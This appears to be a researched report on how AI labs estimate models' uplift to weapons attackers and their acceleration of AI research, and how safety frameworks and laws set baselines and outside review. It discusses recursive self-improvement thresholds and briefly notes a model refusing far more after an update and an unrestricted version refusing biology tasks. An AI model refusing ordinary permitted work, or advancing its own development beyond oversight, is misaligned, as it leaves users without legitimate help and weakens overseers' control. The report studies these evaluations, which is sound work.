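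Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially increase its chance of success. Under the April wording, that would have been hard to distinguish from significant help. The company concluded that the model fell short under the June wording, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

A lab that can clarify its own threshold between tests has a freedom similar to that of a forest developer who chooses among approved methods. Before it published the results for Mythos 5, however, Anthropic had announced that it intended to clarify the threshold, and a threshold that most models cross is of little use. The practical effect was also limited, because Anthropic added new restrictions on advanced biology anyway when it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.

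### What practitioners say about the trials

Labs publish few details of their methods, so for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Only one worked for an AI company, although the researchers had tried to recruit more. Two of the interviewers also worked on Active Site's trial, so the two papers are not fully independent.

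Several interviewees described models that changed during a study. One had designed an experiment around a public model that could run code, then found that it refused far more often after an update. If all participants receive an update together, the trial still measures the effect of a changing product, but not that of a particular model. Interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study.

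Control groups are also becoming harder to define. Search engines now include AI answers, and people who use AI every day may work unusually badly without it, so a control group with no AI is no longer a realistic baseline. If researchers let the control group use older models, they measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new model adds to what people already have. That risk can look small with every release even as the total grows, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if each of five new models makes people 1.3 times as effective as the one before, together they make people 3.7 times as effective.

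People in the control group can secretly use the model, which lowers the measured uplift. One interviewee pointed out that anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose a model raises the average score from 20 to 40, but a third of the control group uses it. The control group then averages about 27, and the measured ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 1.5. Researchers can reduce the problem by blocking websites or by letting people report their use afterwards without penalty. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 control-group members admitted occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

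The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, far more than in most of Anthropic's. But larger studies take longer, and by the time one ends the lab may have released a better model. The lab can rerun a set of automated questions on the new model in an afternoon, but it has to recruit new participants for another trial. This gives labs a legitimate, if convenient, reason to rely on small groups.

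### Why the errors can run either way

A trial can produce too high an estimate of the danger. Active Site's participants worked in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, while an attacker would have to assemble one without attracting attention. Participants also know whether they have the model, so those who have it may try harder because they expect to succeed. Drug trials prevent this with a placebo, but a chatbot trial has no equivalent. When a lab removes the safeguards for a trial, it measures how much the model could help someone who gets past them, which is more than it would help most people.

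Other features of these trials make the danger look smaller than it is. A real attacker could be more determined than a paid volunteer and could spend years on the project instead of days or weeks. A trial tests one route to a weapon, and a model that does not help with that route might help with another. People are also still learning to use AI. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies measure how well people use a model today, when the safety question is often how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

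Averages can also obscure a model's effect on the people who matter most. Suppose a model makes one person in 100 capable of something dangerous and does nothing for the rest. A trial with ten people in the model group has a 90 per cent chance of including no such person. Even if it included one, a single high score might barely raise the average.

Removing the safeguards can also lead developers to underestimate uplift. Anthropic found that the unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused requests or did worse than expected on biological tasks. It suspected that some of the weaknesses experts had noticed were more pronounced in that version than in the released one. It judged that the results were still relevant, but said the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

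Nobody knows the size of most of these errors, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A lab therefore has to judge how much to adjust its result for each one, and even an honest lab may, like the developers of teaching programmes, more readily believe the corrections that suit it.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1

By September 2026, Anthropic's decision about the higher level depended mainly on expert opinion. Specialists tried to develop dangerous scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a few world-leading experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists because it lacked original ideas and strategic judgement and made mistakes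 only an expert would catch.

Its other evidence was mixed. In a repeat of the crop exercise, specialists scored slightly higher than generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. They may well have been right, but they could only estimate what would have happened without it, like customers asked whether they would have bought an efficient fridge without the rebate.

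Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not reached the higher level, but they objected that this conclusion relied too much on the subjective opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Adding or removing one expert like the chemist who gave a 0 could noticeably change the results.

The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model in an automated test of biological design. Human competitors had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and the humans' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. They wanted Anthropic to give the model a larger budget or show that doing so would make no difference. Mythos 5.1 still matched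 the top human performers, so a larger budget could only have made its result more worrying.

Anthropic had already conceded that its automated tests were not enough to base a decision on, and that even experts find it difficult to get a model's best scientific work. This supports the reviewers' concern, because a lab that struggles to get a model's best work in testing may underestimate what the model can do.

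The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had given outsiders early access to test for other dangers. They suggested letting an independent organisation see the unpublished evidence and report its conclusions, as SecureBio had done for a recent Anthropic risk report. Such an organisation could check whether the experts' ratings supported Anthropic's decision, but it could not calculate the model's uplift from them because Anthropic reported no group that had attempted the same work without the model.

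## AI labs' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research

AI labs also estimate how much their models help the labs' own researchers, who use them to build the next models. If AI speeds up AI research, better models could speed it up further. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, models would design and train their successors without people.

As with uplift, a lab has uses for both a high estimate, which advertises its models, and a low one, which helps it argue that dangerous acceleration has not begun. The quantity in question is a ratio:

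acceleration = research progress with AI ÷ research progress without AI

A lab has an acceleration of 2 if AI lets it make in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. This is hard to measure directly because no lab is going to work without AI for a year for comparison, and research progress has no natural unit. Labs and outside researchers have therefore measured simpler things, such as how long a programming task takes, how productive people feel and how much of the code a model wrote.

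### Two trials with open-source programmers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised controlled trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

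AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer describes their effect. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because many of the labs' figures depend on the same kind of judgement. These developers had just done similar tasks with and without AI, so they could judge the difference better than most people, yet they were still wrong by about 40 percentage points.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

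| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither group's saving was statistically significant. METR also warned that the estimates were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

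These selection effects make the measured saving too small. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. If AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 2 hours, it saves 24 hours out of 100, or 24 per cent. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 8 hours out of 80, or 10 per cent.

Other problems arose during the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much.

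Neither trial measured the effect of the tools available in late 2026, and a new one would be harder to run because participants now give up more when they work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more might refuse to take part.

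### Why people can be three times as fast without being three times as productive

Surveys cost less than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, students and founders, how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with it. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

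AI's effects on speed and value differ because people choose different tasks when they have it. In a 40-hour week with AI, a researcher might spend 30 hours on her main project, doing work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and 10 hours on charts and an interactive dashboard that would have taken 75. The week's output would have taken her 120 hours without AI, so she works 3 times as fast. But without AI she would never have spent 75 hours on the charts and dashboard. If they are worth as much to her as 15 hours of unaided work on the main project, her week produces the equivalent of 60 unaided hours instead of 40, so its value rises by a factor of 1.5.

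The increase in the value of work is closer to what matters for acceleration than the increase in speed, but it is harder for people to estimate. It can in principle be larger than the increase in speed, if AI makes possible an important piece of work that nobody could have done before.

METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. They may also have corrected too much, or done work that AI helps with less.

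METR examined seven people who claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the other respondents may not be typical either. These are reasons to treat the survey as a record of what people believe about AI. METR still considers an average gain of up to twofold plausible.

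### Anthropic's staff poll and code counts

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, according to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June. Respondents who followed this wording should have excluded projects like the dashboard. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think about the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their answers too high.

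Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat below 4x, partly because of METR's findings about overestimates, but found the overall picture plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had disclosed too little about the poll, leaving out details such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic to give its own view of the acceleration, so that readers wouldn't have to guess how seriously the company took its staff's answers.

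Anthropic also measures code output. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is probably conservative, because the company's system for identifying Claude's code misses some of it, and other software generated some of the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024.

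The baseline for the eightfold figure is reasonable for code, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and there is little reason to think it would have risen much without AI. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic acknowledges that the count measures quantity rather than quality and that 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the code count implies about research as a whole. If every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, an engineer who used to spend half her week coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that Claude has also sped up the other work or that engineers now add code they would not previously have thought worth writing. Not all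 of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

Anthropic gives an example of work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left the errors in place, so the gain is the value of reducing them, not four years of saved work.

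### When AI writes 90 per cent of the code

The share of work that AI does differs from acceleration and can be much more impressive. The table shows an invented research project that took 100 days before AI. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code. People need 3 days to write the rest and another 3 to direct the AI, and they spend longer on review because there is more code to check.

| Activity | Days without AI | Days with AI |
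|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 6 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 14 |
| Waiting for experiments to run | 35 | 35 |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **80** |

The project takes 80 days instead of 100, a speedup of 1.25 times. Even if writing and reviewing code took no time, it would take 60 days, a speedup of 1.67 times.

This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

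acceleration = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here coding was 30 per cent of the work and became 5 times as fast, so by Amdahl's law the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.32. The extra reviewing reduces that to 1.25. Anthropic cites the same law and reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck at the company.

The share of work that AI does can also understate the acceleration. If an AI agent restarts a crashed experiment overnight, it does very little work but may save the team a day. If such help cut the waiting in the table from 35 days to 20, the project would take 65 days and the acceleration would rise to 1.54, with no change in the share of code that AI writes.

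How far acceleration can go therefore depends partly on whether AI can take over the choice of experiments. Anthropic tested this by deliberately picking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how the session had turned out, and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic discloses both results and warns that the 64 per cent does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

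### The 26 per cent that Claude led

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors.

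IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much they used AI. A separate copy of Claude rated the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude rated none of the work as fully autonomous, but rated more than 90 per cent at the level of collaboration or higher.

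The company thus made this estimate about itself, using evidence that its own product collected and graded. Having a separate copy of the product do the grading helps less than having a separate person do it, because the two copies may share blind spots. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent could also exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. If many tasks were just below the "led" level in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised all of them to it. Claude may also lead tasks that were never holding anyone up, so the rise does not mean that research sped up by a corresponding amount.

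### OpenAI's task-completion rates

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI released in November on how often its agents succeed. Without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

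Converting a completion rate into an estimate of time saved requires further assumptions. Suppose a task would take a researcher 3 hours by hand. She needs 45 minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result, and if the agent fails, she does the whole task herself.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.38 hours | 2.2 |
| 46% | 2.37 hours | 1.3 |
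| 25% | 3 hours | 1.0 |

At a success rate of 25 per cent, the agent saves the researcher nothing. The real savings could be larger, since a failed attempt may still be useful and she can learn which tasks are worth handing over. They could also be smaller if she misses a mistake.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company judged success between January and July. Another AI agent classified each task's outcome and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the published success rates are too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest. Over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

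The same post reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, so time spent on bad ideas also raises the figure. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI points out that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. The company warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these measures, though it believes agents are speeding up research meaningfully.

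OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since OpenAI set the goal, chose the measures and judged the result, it had considerable freedom over when to announce success. Its November update added measures of researchers' opinions and how they spend their time, which may eventually help connect the agents' activity to progress.

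### The survey of 16 people in Anthropic's February report

The figures above mostly helped the labs show progress, but Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to argue that a risk was very low. The risk was that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued mainly that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work of AI research by itself. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out that it could. Anthropic relied primarily on the opinions of 16 employees instead.

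METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would both have chosen that answer, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was low enough to dismiss. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

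Five of the 16 respondents first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they meant, then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But people may feel less free to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form.

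Anthropic followed up only with the 5 of the 16 people whose answers went against its conclusion. Some of the other 11 could also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look less capable, and nobody would have found out. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have removed this bias with little extra effort.

Even after the follow-up, one of the five never directly said that the chance was below 50 per cent. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The report nevertheless said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that this was inaccurate, since 15 people had given final estimates below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered.

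The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It was more concerned that employees, like the developers in its 2025 trial, might be bad at judging such things, especially with a model they had not used for long.

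METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers entirely. For example, AI systems might do all the coding, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only set the direction of the research. A survey about full replacement could miss this acceleration.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. By the time METR did its review, people outside Anthropic had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR's own tests of the model also supported the conclusion. The conclusion was therefore probably correct, but Anthropic's survey provided little evidence for it.

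The review led to corrections. METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and a draft of the review in April. It then wrote a second version, assuming Anthropic would fix two of the problems, including the miscounted answer, and published both versions in May.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted sensitive information, but it did neither. A company with a veto could block unfavourable reviews, so readers would see a biased selection. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, which made it harder to veto quietly. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not veto them.

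### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about twice as fast

By August 2026 Anthropic's position had changed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its new Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell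 from it how close that guess was to two or how easily it could be wrong.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR looked at an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as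 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This method measures the models that the research produced, so nobody has to guess how productive they are. But the result depends on choices in the analysis, and reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so Lorica cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the finding may not extend to more complicated work.

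The 1.9 figure is relative to Anthropic's earlier pace, so it includes the effect of everything that changed, not just AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

If that guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times its old pace. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an acceleration from AI of about 1.6. The same calculation with the lower figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3. Both results leave out any help Anthropic's researchers already got from AI before October 2025, so the acceleration compared with having no AI at all would be higher.

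Outsiders cannot check much of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

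## Choice of comparison and outside review in AI safety rules

AI labs estimate uplift and acceleration partly to decide whether they can release a model and which safeguards it needs. Most large labs publish a safety framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the lab will do if a model has them. Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend as much on the lab's choice of comparison as on the model.

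Suppose people attempting a harmful task succeed 10 per cent of the time with a search engine, 25 per cent with last year's AI models and 30 per cent with a new model. The new model's uplift is a factor of 3 compared with the search engine, but only 1.2 compared with last year's models. Both figures are correct, but if the lab's rule is to add safeguards when a model at least doubles people's chance of success, the lab must add them only if it uses the search engine as the baseline.

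### How the total disappears

A lab that always compares a new model with the previous one may never reach its own threshold, which one trial practitioner described as a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 3, and the next two models raise the success rate to 60 and then 90 per cent. Starting from the search engine, the four steps are uplifts of 2.5, 1.2, 2 and 1.5. None reaches 3, yet people are nine times as likely to succeed as with the search engine. No later model can reach the threshold, because going from 90 to 100 per cent is an uplift of only 1.1.

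A lab that compares its model only with those of rivals can miss harm that the models cause together. Suppose two labs each have a model that gives attackers a 30 per cent chance of success. Each lab can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker who lost access to it would use the other. But if both labs withdrew their models, the success rate would fall to 25 per cent. The labs' estimates add up to zero, although the two models together add 5 percentage points. This is the opposite of the error in the earlier insurance company example, where adding up separate estimates for each cause counted some job losses twice.

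The reported risk also depends on the order of release. The first lab to reach 30 per cent has to report the increase, while a rival that releases an equally capable model a month later can report no marginal risk.

A new model can add risk even if its capabilities are identical to those of a model already available, when both have safeguards. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each lab's safeguards, the chance of getting dangerous help is 10 per cent with one model available and 19 per cent with two, assuming the safeguards fail independently. A lab that compares only the models' capabilities will miss this increase.

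### Baselines in four frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of the problem by tying some of their thresholds to a fixed date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date for new chemical and biological weapons. Its test is whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The policy gives no baseline for known weapons.

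Comparing against a fixed date captures the total impact since then, but the comparison gets harder to test each year. A lab that wanted a 2023 control group would need working 2023 models and people who had not learned to use newer ones. It would probably have to estimate part of this baseline instead of measuring it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 refers to uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". That phrase alone doesn't specify whether the comparison assumes the attacker already has other AI models. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, set its highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Taken literally, that threshold excludes a model if a rival's model already enables the same attack. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that many thresholds do not specify whether the people in the baseline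 have AI help.

| Framework | Baseline | Provision about rivals | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | Company may cite rivals' models to justify going ahead, but must explain the comparison | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with extra approval if marginal risk is important |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for biology | Company may reduce safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
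| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Additional expected harm" | Adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures | Internal safety councils |
| Meta, 2025 | What the model "uniquely" enables | Implied by the word "uniquely" | Senior leaders |

OpenAI's provision is the most explicit. Fortune (2025) quotes its summary, which says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out, the change must also not increase overall risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk would increase, which is a counterfactual question.

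OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI is rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the existing version in September, when it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first such rating, according to *Path to Astra*.

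### A change in the baseline for research speed

Anthropic changed the comparison behind its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date its August Risk Report applies to. The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, so that the overall pace stayed the same.

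Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so models would now gain only 4 points a year if researchers worked without AI. With AI, they still gain 10. Progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than in the past. Under the July wording, the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, so a lab in this position would be well below it.

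Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace could be a reason to expect that pace to continue. This is sensible, since a constant pace is less alarming than a rising one. But a company whose research depended heavily on AI could stay below the threshold, and might then accelerate quickly if whatever was slowing it went away.

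The definition also affects when outside review is required. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public version of its Risk Report omits important information. If the company's own estimate falls below the threshold, the policy therefore doesn't require an outside check of that estimate. As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Anthropic has invited reviews voluntarily, but it could stop doing so.

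### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the natural measure for a single decision because it measures the difference the decision makes. If a dangerous procedure is already easy to find by searching, a lab that withholds a model to keep the procedure secret gives up the model's benefits without protecting anyone. Comparing a model with having no AI at all also makes every capable model look dangerous, including one that is safer than the model its users would otherwise choose.

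Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. Its earlier policies committed it to keeping the absolute risk of its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

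This argument depends on another counterfactual, which is what rivals would do if Anthropic paused. They might continue regardless, but they might also slow down because they had less competition or because the pause led governments to act. Anthropic knows much more about its own plans than about how others would respond to them. It also has a commercial reason to believe a pause would achieve little.

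### The case for absolute risk

People harmed by an attack gain nothing from knowing that the attacker could have used a different company's model. Governments deciding how much to spend on vaccines or disease surveillance need to know the total risk, and marginal estimates that are all close to zero would mislead them.

A lab that relies on marginal risk also has to judge how dangerous its rivals' models are, usually without seeing unreleased models or testing safeguards thoroughly. It has an incentive to conclude that those models are as dangerous as its own, because that makes the risk it adds look smaller. Each release can become part of the next lab's baseline, so one lab's optimistic judgement of its marginal risk may loosen the standard for everyone.

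In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the excuse a lab might otherwise offer as "you should see the other guy". If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

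The policy also commits Anthropic to more caution in two situations that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their precautions. But Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It could still choose to be cautious then, but these commitments would not require it to.

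A lab can easily report both figures, and the example at the start of this section shows why it should. The uplift of 1.2 helps decide whether to release this particular model. The uplift of 3 measures how much danger has accumulated since search engines were the best tool, and a lab that publishes only the lower figure hides most of that increase.

Shared rules would make it harder for developers to justify going ahead by pointing to their rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a lab would pass it.

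### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have all written rules for the largest AI developers. None of them makes developers use a standard baseline.

| Rules | What the company must produce | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk assessment and report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
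| California SB 53 | Public safety framework; public summary of risk assessments for new models | None required, but the company must disclose any outside role | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California, from January 2027 | None required | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must assess severe risks and explain to the AI Office why they consider them acceptable. They can use several methods, including human uplift trials.

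The code comes closest to requiring an independent check, since signatories must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if they search and find nobody suitable, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception is another comparison with an earlier model, but it leaves less room than a simple uplift ratio for risk to build up in small steps across successive models, because the new model generally has to score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from minor differences.

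The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. These powers also apply to companies that refused to sign the code.

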